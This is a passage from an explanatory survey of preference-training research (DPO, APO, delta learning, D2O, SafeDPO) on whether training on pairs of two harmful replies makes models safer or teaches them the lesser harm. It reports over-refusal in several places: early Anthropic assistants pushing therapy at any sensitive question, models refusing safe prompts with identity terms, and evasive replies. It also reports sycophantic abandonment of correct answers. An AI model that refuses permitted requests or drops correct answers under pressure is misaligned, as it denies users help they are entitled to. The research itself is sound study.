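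### Holding the chosen reply in place

A common remedy for displacement is to add the SFT loss to the DPO loss, so that the probability of the chosen reply can't fall far. In a toy example in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), plain DPO drives the probabilities of both replies to zero, and the added term prevents this. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also credits such a term with largely suppressing the decline of the chosen replies, though it did not test training without the term. In Razin's experiment, the term stopped the fall in refusals.

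However, most of the chosen replies in that experiment were refusals, so it was right to keep them likely. When the chosen reply is M, the extra term again trains the model to imitate M. A loss designed to resist displacement, such as the one Pipano and colleagues propose, would also protect a harmful chosen reply as much as a good one.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, make the direction depend on how good the chosen reply is compared with what the model would write itself. If the chosen reply would score 8 out of 10 and the rejected one 6, a model that usually scores 9 gets worse by making the chosen reply more likely. They offer two losses, using the same s(y) as DPO:

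APO-zero: loss = −σ(s(chosen)) + σ(s(rejected))

APO-down: loss = σ(s(chosen)) − σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, and is meant for chosen replies that are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers the probability of both, the rejected one more, and is meant for chosen replies that are worse than the model's own. In the three-reply example, APO-zero taken to its limit would make the model always give M, and APO-down would make it always refuse. A real model has more than one alternative to M and S, and APO-down doesn't specify which of them should become more likely.

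The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the losses and scored it on difficult questions with known answers, which tested general ability rather than harm. In one dataset, weaker models wrote about 80% of the chosen replies. In another, GPT-4 Turbo produced the chosen replies by improving Llama's own.

| Average change in score (percentage points) | Mostly weaker chosen replies | Improved chosen replies |
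|---|---|---|
| APO-down | +0.6 | −5.2 |
| DPO | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| SFT on chosen replies | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| APO-zero | −2.0 | +2.9 |

In the middle column, APO-down leads the other methods by 1.4 to 2.6 points, while each method's score typically varied by about one point between checkpoints. APO-down also had the best average on that dataset in a later version of the test. The right-hand column shows how much worse the results can be when the direction is wrong. To choose the right direction, a developer needs to know whether the model would do better than the chosen reply, which the label doesn't record.

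Plain DPO behaved like APO-zero early in training, with high scores for both replies, and like APO-down later, with low scores for both. The effect of training on a both-harmful pair may therefore depend partly on when the developer stops.

### Does DPO imitate harmful winners?

Duan and colleagues base their claim on the part of DPO's loss that rewards a higher π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen). But the loss only compares this ratio with the same ratio for the rejected reply, so it can decrease when M rises while S falls, when both rise but M rises more, or when both fall but S falls more. The claim holds in the first two cases and fails in the third, at least for the chosen text itself.

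The weight in DPO's gradient depends on how far the model has already separated the two replies, and it starts at one half for every pair, whatever the difference in harm. This casts doubt on their other argument, that the weight stops working properly when the replies are almost equally harmful.

As evidence, they report that after DPO their model's replies fell into two groups by harmlessness score, one of them close to the average for the rejected replies. This is consistent with the model imitating harmful chosen replies, but the same pattern would appear if it had failed to improve on some prompts. They also found that both SFT on the chosen replies and DPO made the model less harmful overall.

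The claim is stronger when developers run SFT on the chosen replies before DPO, as they often do and as Chehbouni and colleagues did. Rafailov and colleagues added this round for Anthropic's data because they had no suitable fine-tuned model to start from and wanted a reference model closer to the one that had generated the data. The model is then trained to imitate the harmful winners before DPO begins, and DPO measures every later change relative to that trained model.

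In the three-reply example, suppose SFT stops halfway to its best fit, leaving the model at 15% refusals, 65% M and 20% S. If the model again has a separate number for each kind of reply, DPO then ends at 7% refusals, 90% M and 3% S. Without the SFT stage, DPO ended at 19% refusals.

DPO may undo some of the imitation. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts a later argument by Rafailov and co-workers that DPO inevitably makes the chosen replies less likely. The argument is clearest if SFT has already made the model the best possible imitator of those replies, since any further change must make it a worse one. But this doesn't necessarily make the model safer. If SFT had fitted the model perfectly, it would give M 90% of the time and S 10%, and DPO would then move it to 99% M and 1% S. The chosen replies become less likely on average, because a tenth of them were S, but the model still never refuses.

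## Can a model learn to do better than both replies it was shown?

DPO's loss depends only on how two replies differ, so it doesn't reflect whether both are unacceptable. This might sometimes help. If the difference between a severely harmful reply and a milder one teaches the model to be less harmful in general, the model might learn to write better replies than the one labelled "chosen". A developer who discards every pair of harmful replies would then lose useful data, especially on prompts where the model almost never writes a good reply.

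Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, make the general form of this argument. "Delta" is their word for the difference in quality between two replies. They propose that there are natural preference pairs for which two conditions hold:

1. **Low absolute utility:** the chosen reply is no better than what the model can already do, so imitating it makes the model worse or at best doesn't help.
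2. **Extrapolated gain:** preference training on the pair makes the model better than the chosen reply.

Utility here can be anything a developer wants more of. The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, not that every pair with a better and a worse reply will work.

### Counting bold headings

For their first test, Geng and colleagues defined utility as the number of bold section headings in a reply. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, normally writes 5.9 of them. The team trained it on replies with fewer headings and then counted again on new prompts:

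| Training | Headings per reply afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on replies with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on replies with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both replies with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT on replies with three headings pulled the model towards those replies. DPO on the same replies raised the number of headings to 81, although no reply in the training pairs had more than three. The model had begun to turn nearly every word into a heading, so extrapolation doesn't stop at a sensible point.

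The team included the row with two headings preferred to three as a control, but it is the closest to the case of harm, where less is better. If each heading were a harmful detail, both replies would be harmful, and the model would still have ended up with fewer harmful details than either. So a model shown two bad replies can learn to reduce what makes them bad, and go most of the way to eliminating it.

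### Learning from weak and wrong answers

The main experiment concerned general quality. It started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had been through SFT but not preference training. For about 265,000 prompts, a small model wrote every chosen reply and an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected reply. Nobody judged the replies, because the team simply assumed that the larger model's were better. These are the average scores on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding and following instructions:

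| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen replies | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original data | Several models, many far larger | 63.0 |

Tülu improved even when the chosen replies came from a model that scored 11 points lower. The best of the small pairs matched the original dataset, for which GPT-4o had picked the best replies from a pool of strong models. SFT on the chosen replies helped only when a model stronger than Tülu had written them.

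The team also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. The gains grew with the quality gap until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made Tülu worse. In both, the preferred replies came from the largest model and the rejected ones from another large model. Training made both the preferred and rejected replies less likely, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this hurt Tülu because both were much better than its own.

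But a weak model still gets many answers right, so pairs in which both answers are wrong are a closer parallel to both-harmful pairs. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B only on such pairs. If the shortest path through a network has length 5, for example, a proposed path of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. After DPO on 4,000 pairs, up to 7% of the model's answers became correct, and its remaining wrong answers were up to 9% less wrong. These are the best results from several settings, on test sets of only about 40 to 60 questions. Still, the model gave some right answers after training on pairs that contained none. Path length helps here because it is a single scale with the right answer at one end.

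### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that answers yes or no. Each model is a direction in a many-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the ideal one. A student learns to prefer one teacher's answers to a less accurate teacher's. On average, each training step moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. Since the better teacher's direction is closer to the ideal, this difference always points partly towards the ideal, even if both teachers are worse than the student.

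The difference also contains the teachers' errors, so the proof needs a condition:

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) − α_0 × overlap > 0

Here α_c, α_r and α_0 are the cosines of the angles that the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student make with the ideal. Each cosine approaches 1 as its model approaches perfection. The first term is the useful signal. It grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The overlap measures how far the teachers' difference points in the same wrong direction as the student's existing errors. When there are many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely point in the same direction. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of possible pairs of teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate can improve a student that is 80% accurate.

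The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. In that example, if the errors don't overlap at all, stopping training at the best point raises the student from 80% to about 80.2%, while training indefinitely would lower it to 57%. The proof explains why a difference can help, but it doesn't explain why Tülu gained far more than this.

The condition also suggests how training on pairs of harmful replies could go wrong. Suppose a model's fault is that it helps with crimes politely, and raters usually favour the politer of two harmful replies. The training data would then reward politeness, which is already part of how the model misbehaves. Extra dimensions protect against errors that line up by chance, but they wouldn't protect against this overlap, because it would come from the raters' taste.

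### Does the chosen reply matter more than the gap?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the same Tülu model and concluded that the quality of the chosen replies matters most. They used a reward model to sort five replies to each prompt from best to worst, and trained on different combinations. One of their tests was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers against those of a reference model. Tülu scored 12.7 before DPO. With the worst reply always rejected, its score afterwards rose with the quality of the chosen one:

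| Chosen reply | AlpacaEval 2 | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| High | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best | 36.5 | 80.4 |

When the best reply was always the chosen one, the AlpacaEval score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 as the rejected reply varied. In a further test, better chosen replies added 7 to 9 points when the gap between chosen and rejected replies stayed about the same. Widening that gap without changing the chosen replies added only about 1 point.

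These results conflict less than the two papers' conclusions do. In both, poor chosen replies still improved Tülu on this test. The quality of the chosen replies mattered in Geng's experiments too, where Tülu's AlpacaEval score ranged from 15.8 to 36.1 depending on which small model wrote them. Averaging over 11 benchmarks, Geng's team found that quality stopped mattering much only once the chosen replies were about as good as Tülu's own. Quality also made little difference on some of Pan's tests, as the mathematics column shows. The gaps in Pan's data may also have been so large that widening them no longer helped, but we can't check this because the teams measured quality on different scales.

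The papers disagree about whether a model can surpass the replies it learns from. Pan and colleagues call it unreasonable to expect replies much better than the chosen ones, and offer a proof that DPO can't change the probability of a good reply that is missing from the data. But the proof assumes that each reply's probability is separate from the others. That isn't true of real models, and if it were, the jump from three headings to 81 couldn't have happened.

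Another of their results is more useful here. If the chosen and rejected replies are independent draws and training minimises the DPO loss completely, the new probability of a reply y is proportional to:

π_ref(y) × (π_w(y) / π_l(y))^(1/β)

Here π_w(y) and π_l(y) are the reply's frequencies among the chosen and the rejected replies. With β at 0.1, a reply that is twice as common among the chosen replies as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by 2^10, or about 1,000. A slight difference between the two groups can therefore move a model far beyond the average chosen reply. But if both replies in every pair are harmful, a refusal appears in neither group. Its ratio is then 0/0, so the formula doesn't determine whether refusals will become more or less common.

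Both papers also suggest that a pair is less useful when its chosen reply is much worse than what the model already writes. Geng's weakest dataset helped less than the quality gap between its chosen and rejected replies predicted. Training Tülu to prefer low-quality replies over the worst ones in one of Pan's datasets lowered its instruction-following score from 74.3 to 66.5. If an assistant already refuses most harmful requests, the chosen reply in nearly every both-harmful pair is much worse than what it would write.

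### What else separates the two replies?

A model can learn from any regular difference between chosen and rejected replies, including differences nobody meant to teach. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained a model with one billion parameters on data from single pairs of models, as Geng's team had done. Its average score fell by 0.1 points, whereas the original data, from many models, raised it by 4.8. They blame stylistic habits. If a feature such as bullet points appears in a share p_c of chosen replies and an independent share p_r of rejected ones, it predicts the label on its own with this accuracy:

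accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

Suppose 60% of the milder harmful replies contain hesitant wording, but only 20% of the severe ones do. Guessing from that wording alone would identify the chosen reply 70% of the time, so a model could learn to hesitate before helping. The difference between the chosen and rejected replies may not even concern harm, since the clinicians studied by Elhassan and colleagues often preferred an answer they considered no safer.

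Differences that aren't visible in the replies can also help. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct factual answer when a user objects. The rate was about 12% before DPO. Training that preferred a large Qwen model's replies to a small one's raised it to 35%, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%. They found no example of this behaviour in the pairs. So preference training can nearly remove a fault that no pair shows, which is the best support for the idea that a model could learn to refuse from pairs that contain no refusals. But the two Qwen models differed greatly in this fault, and their replies evidently reflected that difference. In HH-RLHF, both replies usually come from the same model, so only the rater's choice separates them.

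If a model improved after training on pairs of harmful replies, that wouldn't prove it had learned to avoid harm. In *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model scored about 71.1% on mathematics before DPO. Training it to prefer one wrong solution to another raised this to 71.9%, and training it to prefer right solutions to wrong ones raised it to 73.0%. Even training it to prefer wrong solutions to right ones gave a small gain, so something other than correctness must account for part of the improvement.

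### Does a milder harm lead towards refusing?

In one invented pair, a user wants messages that will frighten a former partner. The rejected reply contains five threats. The chosen reply shows more concern for the victim, warning that the messages could terrify her, and contains only one threat. A model that goes further in both respects shows still more concern and writes no threats, which amounts to refusing. This is the same kind of extrapolation as in the example where two headings are preferred to three.

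In the second pair, a user asks how to steal from an employer. The rejected reply cheerfully gives exact steps for billing the company through a fake supplier. The chosen reply courteously mentions that some people invent suppliers. It is politer and less detailed, so a model that goes further in that direction becomes politer and vaguer while still helping with the theft. If its replies became vague enough, they would be useless to the thief and do little harm. But the model would not have learned to decline, because both replies in the pair help the thief. It might still supply the details if the user asked for them.

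The label is the same in both cases. A real dataset would contain pairs of both kinds, and the outcome would depend on their mix and on what the model already associates with the difference between the replies in each pair. A model that has often seen concern for a victim followed by a refusal could generalize to refusing more easily than one that hasn't. The model might also become reluctant to answer harmless questions, because nothing in the first pair shows where reluctance should stop.

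Extrapolation is somewhat more plausible because refusing isn't the only good outcome. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares o3, which OpenAI trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which it trained to give a safe answer where it can. If safe answers count as success, a model can approach it gradually by leaving out dangerous details. In the theft case, though, a good answer might explain how companies detect fake suppliers, and a model doesn't produce that explanation just by being vaguer about how to create one.

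A model can fail to learn to refuse even when the chosen replies are refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) used DPO to train a small Brazilian Portuguese model to prefer good refusals to its own harmful replies. The model ranked the training pairs almost perfectly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), models trained with SFT and then DPO refused every harmful request in Hausa, but 94–95% of their refusals were of low quality. The paper attributes this to SFT teaching a model how to refuse and DPO teaching it when. If so, training on pairs of harmful replies can at most make a model use refusals it already knows how to write.

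### What tests on safety data have found

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would mean training a model only on pairs of harmful replies, labelled by which is less harmful, and then checking whether it refuses more. One reason may be that safety researchers often discard these pairs before training, as Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) did in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*.

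Geng and colleagues did run six safety tests on their Tülu models. Some measured refusals of unsafe requests, and others measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Higher scores are safer:

| Preference data | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 |
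| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3's original data | 95.6 | 79.1 |

Refusals hardly changed, partly because they had little room to improve, but jailbreak resistance fell with every dataset. The team attributes the largest drop to the preferred replies coming from Qwen 3B, which is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. That can't explain the Llama result, because Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B (80.5 to 74.4), and Tülu still lost eight points when trained to prefer Llama 3B's replies. The team suspects that the prompts, which they took from Tülu's general-purpose dataset, didn't bring out useful differences in safety.

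Training on safety data gives mixed results that are hard to attribute to any one kind of pair. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) reports training models with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, always using the safer reply as the chosen one. After training, a Mistral model replied safely to 45% of 500 harmful instructions, and a Llama 3 model to 78%. A variant that cuts both replies to the same length raised these figures to 82% and 87%. The paper's explanation is that safe and unsafe replies usually differ in their opening words, because one starts to refuse and the other to comply. Pairs of two harmful replies mostly lack that contrast, and the experiment didn't separate them from the other pairs.

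The most direct evidence is still the small test by Razin and colleagues, in which DPO on pairs of non-refusals made two chat models refuse less often. The result is evidence against the idea that a model can learn to refuse from pairs in which both replies comply, although the labels on those pairs didn't measure harm.

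## Do models trained on this data treat the lesser harm as acceptable?

Several teams have trained models on datasets in which a third to a half of the chosen replies are harmful, then tested how the models behave. These datasets mix pairs in which both replies are harmful with every other kind of pair, so the results show the effect of the whole dataset and give only indirect evidence about the both-harmful pairs.

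A model that has come to accept the lesser harm would give mildly harmful help where it could have refused. It would give mildly harmful replies in place of severely harmful ones, but would refuse no more often than it did before training. A model that has learned to avoid harm would give fewer harmful replies, both mild and severe.

Many studies report only an average harmfulness score, which can't distinguish these outcomes. Suppose a severely harmful reply scores 3, a mildly harmful one 1 and a refusal −3, and a model starts with 70% severe replies and 30% refusals. Its average is 1.2. If every severe reply becomes mild and the refusal rate stays at 30%, the average falls to −0.2. It also falls to −0.2 if the harmful replies stay severe but the refusal rate rises to about 53%.

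The data could also teach other habits. Nearly half of the chosen conversations in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF are harmless only because the assistant failed to give a usable answer, so a model could learn to reply that it doesn't understand. Or it could learn to refuse anything that looks risky. Each habit should show up differently in tests:

| What the model has learned | Harmful requests | Harmless requests that look risky |
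|---|---|---|
| The lesser harm is acceptable | Milder help, no extra refusals | Ordinary answers |
| Not understanding is safe | Confused or evasive replies | Confused or evasive replies |
| Refusing is safe | Refusals | Refusals |

One model can have all three habits, on different prompts.

### Anthropic's early assistants refused too much

Earlier in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. The assistants recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which made them much less useful.

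The researchers concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They used their preference model to score an assistant's replies to new prompts, and compared these scores with those of the replies in the comparison data. The assistant's scores were in the upper tail of the data on red-team prompts, but in the ordinary range on helpfulness prompts.

The assistant scored better than a typical chosen reply from the red-teaming comparisons, which suggests it hadn't just learned to produce the kind of reply that usually wins them. Reinforcement learning makes this possible because it rewards the assistant for replies it writes itself, and these can include refusals even where the original pair had none. As long as the preference model has learned from other pairs to score refusals highly, the assistant can do better than the less harmful reply in a pair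 where both are harmful.

Some of the gain may not be real, since the score came from the same preference model that had supplied the reward. When Bai and colleagues trained two preference models on separate halves of the data and used only one to train an assistant, the other eventually gave that assistant lower scores than the first did. Crowdworkers found assistants trained on both kinds of data much less harmful than those trained only for helpfulness. But they compared replies side by side, so their judgments also measure only relative harm.

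An assistant with a high average score can also still give mildly harmful help on some prompts. Anthropic used the preference score directly as the reward, so moving from severe to mild harm could raise the reward as much as moving from mild harm to a refusal. The researchers suggested that a stronger penalty for bad behaviour might improve the worst replies.

They attributed the stock replies to a gap in the data. In their view, a better answer to a harmful request would explain why the request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. They called an assistant that does this a "hostage negotiator". But every conversation continued from the worse reply, so the data showed the models only what not to do, and they never learned what a sophisticated answer might look like after the first turn.

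The forced choice can make a model worse without teaching it to accept harm. Labeling one of two harmful replies as less harmful can push a model away from the worse one, but it doesn't show it a good reply, and a stock refusal is easy for the model to find. The labels may not be the only cause, though. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, without changing the red-teaming labels.

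### Models that reply that they don't understand

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models to imitate the chosen replies before applying DPO. Anthropic never trained its assistants to imitate those replies. Imitation lets harmful chosen replies influence a model more directly.

The team trained each model on three versions of HH-RLHF: the helpfulness half alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version that excluded samples whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested the models on XSTest, which contains unsafe requests as well as harmless ones that resemble them, such as asking how to kill someone in a video game. Each model replied to every prompt 25 times.

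| Model | Training data | Refuses unsafe requests | Refuses safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0% | 0% |
| | Full | 61% | 34% |
| | Filtered | 49% | 23% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 1% | 0% |
| | Full | 44% | 16% |
| | Filtered | 39% | 17% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 1% | 0% |
| | Full | 63% | 26% |
| | Filtered | 59% | 21% |

Adding the harmlessness data raised the share of unsafe requests the models refused from almost zero to around half, even though more than 40% of the data's chosen replies are harmful. On balance, the data didn't teach these models to comply with such requests.

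But a reply counted as a "refusal" here if it contained any of a list of phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "i am a computer program". The team found that the models had also become more likely to apologise for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the replies from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness half alone. The team traces this to the many chosen replies in which the assistant doesn't know what to say.

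Phrase matching also cannot detect acceptance of mild harm. Between 37% and 56% of the replies to unsafe requests contained none of the phrases. Those replies could be full instructions for a crime, a half-hearted hint, a refusal worded differently or gibberish. The question about homeless friends in the murder dialogue would probably have been in this group. A reply that began with an apology and then helped would have counted as a refusal, particularly as the team cut replies off after 50 tokens, or a few sentences.

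In the audit, about 56% of the chosen conversations were either acceptable or unhelpful, and the other 44% were harmful. A model that copied this mixture would fail to help with a little over half of harmful requests and help with the rest. These models' refusal rates, 44% to 63%, are roughly consistent with that. The match may be partly luck, since the prompts differ and the phrase list must miss many unhelpful replies. Still, we'd expect rates like these if the models had learned the whole mixture, including the harmful part.

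The refusals of safe requests suggest that the models relied heavily on vocabulary. In a second test, the team inserted each of the identity terms into XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those with the word "hispanic", but only 20% of those with "older" and 30% of those with "young". Words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness half of the data, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness half, and a model can pick up such associations without learning anything about harm.

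Filtering out the identity terms reduced most of the needless refusals, but it also reduced refusals of unsafe requests by between 3 and 12 percentage points. Some of the apparent safety may have come from the same associations, although the filtered models also had less training data. No version removed only the harmful chosen replies from the harmlessness data, so the experiment didn't isolate their effect.

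In *Safer-Instruct* (2023), SFT on HH-RLHF alone made a model considerably more harmless, and subsequent DPO on the same data added nothing. The paper suggests this may be because both replies in a pair came from the same model and were too alike to give a strong signal. The resulting model may have become more harmless partly by being evasive, even in ordinary conversation. Asked to imagine being a hundred-year-old tree facing loggers, it replied, "I don't think I can do that." When a user wanted to write a post about Hawaii, it replied that it was curious why.

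### Did imitation make the models more toxic?

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four models with up to about 7 billion parameters on roughly 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF in *More RLHF, More Trust?*. They tested the models before training, after SFT, and after a final stage of either DPO or PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Anthropic had used.

To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model write five continuations for each of about 1,200 sentences that tend to draw offensive ones. They scored the continuations with the Perspective API and kept the worst score for each sentence. Toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell again after PPO or DPO, leaving almost no net change.

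Li and colleagues attribute the rise to toxic language in the chosen replies. Perspective scored 5.7% of the chosen replies above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. By their explanation, the model learns some of that language during SFT, and the later stage reduces it because the rejected reply is usually more toxic.

These changes in toxicity would be expected if imitating the preferred replies teaches a model to produce the lesser harm and training on comparisons partly reverses this. But the changes were small enough to be noise, and the models had also imitated the helpfulness data. No run excluded the preferred replies that were toxic. Perspective also tends to give low toxicity scores to polite replies that help with a crime.

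Another of their tests comes closer to measuring what a model treats as acceptable. The researchers gave the models 983 descriptions of morally wrong actions and asked whether each action was against human morality. Before training, the models wrongly answered "no" 56.8% of the time on average. The figure fell to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO, so training on HH-RLHF seems to have made the models less likely to treat wrongdoing as acceptable.

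The study's results on prejudice make this less convincing. When the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about social groups, agreement rose from under 40% to over 80%, mostly during SFT. Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness data made the models more inclined to agree with users. The right answer to every question in the ethics test was "yes", so a model that had become more likely to say yes would have improved on that test too. Including some innocent actions would have shown whether the models could tell them from wrong ones.

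The researchers also estimated the effect of individual training pairs by approximating how much a test result would change if one pair counted slightly more in training. In one pair, a user asks how to steal an identity. One reply recommends malware that can pose as the victim's web browser, and the other asks how the user plans to carry out the theft. The researchers estimated that this pair reduced the largest Pythia model's improvement on the ethics test.

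Few estimates exist for pairs in which neither reply refuses. This one supports the worry about such data, but it covers only one pair, which the researchers picked because it looked likely to do damage. They didn't retrain the model without that pair.

### Training without the chosen replies

If harmful chosen replies are a problem, a model should do better when they are replaced. Duan and colleagues tried this with Alpaca-7B, the model that had also written the replies in BeaverTails. They took one pair of replies for each of about 14,000 prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, kept the rejected reply, and replaced the chosen one with 11 replies that Alpaca wrote under instructions that included moral guidance.

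Their method is called D2O, short for distributional dispreference optimization. With s(y) again standing for how much more likely a reply has become since training began, scaled by β, the loss is:

loss = −ln σ(average of s(y₁), …, s(y₁₁) − s(rejected))

This is DPO's loss with the average of Alpaca's own replies in place of the chosen one. Averaging limits the damage if one of the 11 happens to be harmful. The table gives scores from a harmfulness model, where lower is better, and the share of replies that GPT-4 preferred to those of the original Alpaca:

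| Training | Replies made more likely | Replies made less likely | Harmfulness | Wins over Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.36 | – |
| Unlearning | – | Rejected | 1.21 | 20% |
| SFT | Chosen | – | −0.35 | 35% |
| SFT | Alpaca's own | – | −1.44 | 41% |
| DPO, pairs labelled by GPT-3.5 | AI-chosen | AI-rejected | −0.73 | 45% |
| DPO | Chosen | Rejected | −1.02 | 32% |
| DPO, full dataset | Chosen | Rejected | −3.16 | 40% |
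| DPO | Alpaca's own | Rejected | −2.97 | 52% |
| D2O | Alpaca's own | Rejected | −4.27 | 62% |

For DPO, "more likely" and "less likely" compare the two replies with each other. Three other methods that compare chosen with rejected replies, trained on the same pairs as the smaller DPO run, scored between −1.40 and 0.55.

SFT on the chosen replies alone lowered Alpaca's score from 1.36 to −0.35. This is expected because those replies are safer than the dataset's average. The model could be giving safe replies more often, giving milder harmful ones, or both.

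The chosen replies were still poor training examples. Replacing them with Alpaca's own replies lowered harmfulness by 1.1 points under SFT and by nearly 2 points under DPO. This is some of the better evidence that harmful chosen replies keep a model from becoming less harmful, but the replacement set was also several times larger, and it replaced good chosen replies along with bad ones.

Duan and colleagues also ran their method without the self-written replies, so that training only made the rejected replies less likely. Harmfulness was −0.91, almost the same as the −1.02 in the smaller DPO experiment, which included the chosen replies. On this measure, then, the human-chosen replies were close to useless, but this doesn't show that they taught the model to be harmful.

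D2O's success depends on having good replies to learn from. Without the instructions given to Alpaca for writing its replies, the score was 1.09, barely better than with no training. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the value of rejected replies than the paper's title, *Negating Negatives*, suggests.

The run on the full dataset is evidence against the view that both-harmful pairs ruin a model. It used 23 times as many human labels as the smaller DPO run and beat it by more than 2 points, even though nearly half of the pairs in the dataset contain two unsafe replies. Still, some of the trained model's sampled replies contained methods of theft or offensive language. Duan and colleagues blame the harmful chosen replies, but Alpaca might have kept some of its old behaviour. To tell the two explanations apart, they would have had to check whether those replies were milder than Alpaca's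 earlier answers to the same prompts.

### Removing the harmful winners

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *SafeDPO*. They used a version of PKU-SafeRLHF that has about 27,000 training pairs and records separately which reply is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe at all. They ran DPO on different versions of this data, each time starting from the same Alpaca model, which had already been through SFT on the dataset.

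One version used the helpfulness labels but removed every pair with an unsafe winner, to find out whether filtering alone would make a model safe. Another used the harmlessness labels on all pairs. Their own method, SafeDPO, starts from the helpfulness labels, swaps the labels when an unsafe reply has beaten a safe one, and drops every pair in which both are unsafe. It also demands an extra margin between safe and unsafe replies. GPT-5.1 judged the results on XSTest:

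| Training data | Harmless replies to unsafe requests | Refusals of safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels, all pairs | 14.5% | 0% |
| Helpfulness labels, no unsafe winners | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmlessness labels, all pairs | 81.5% | 4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Removing pairs whose preferred reply was unsafe raised the share of harmless replies by only 12 percentage points. Both-harmful pairs can't account for all of that increase, because the filter also removed pairs in which an unsafe reply had beaten a safe one, and those directly train a model to prefer harm. The labels in this run also marked the more *helpful* reply rather than the less harmful one, and the more helpful reply to a harmful request may well be the more dangerous.

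The third row is more relevant. That run used DPO, with every both-harmful pair labelled by which reply was less harmful, and the model still gave harmless replies to 163 of XSTest's 200 unsafe requests. When all the pairs had helpfulness labels instead, it gave harmless replies to 29. A model can evidently train on many labels for the less harmful reply and become much safer, as long as the data also includes pairs in which a safe reply is preferred to an unsafe one.

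The model trained on the harmlessness labels still gave harmful replies to 37 requests, while SafeDPO, which drops the pairs where both replies are harmful, gave none. The two runs also differ in two other ways. SafeDPO adds a margin for pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, but on the dataset's own test prompts, Kim and colleagues found that SafeDPO was already very safe with the margin set to zero, and that adding the margin to ordinary DPO didn't make it comparably safe. SafeDPO also ranks pairs of safe replies by helpfulness instead of harmlessness, which shouldn't make a model more cautious. The both-harmful pairs may well have caused the 37 failures, though the researchers never tested this by removing only those pairs.

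A later comparison weakens the suspicion. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained open models from eight families, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, on PKU-SafeRLHF. On four sets of harmful requests, DPO and SafeDPO both came out among the safest methods, although only SafeDPO drops the both-harmful pairs. (The DPO runs presumably used safety labels, given how unsafe Kim's model was with helpfulness labels.)

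The starting models may explain the difference. Cherednichenko and Klypa began with SFT on general instructions, whereas Kim and colleagues began with SFT on the safety dataset, including its unsafe replies. DPO has less to undo if the model hasn't first learned to imitate them.

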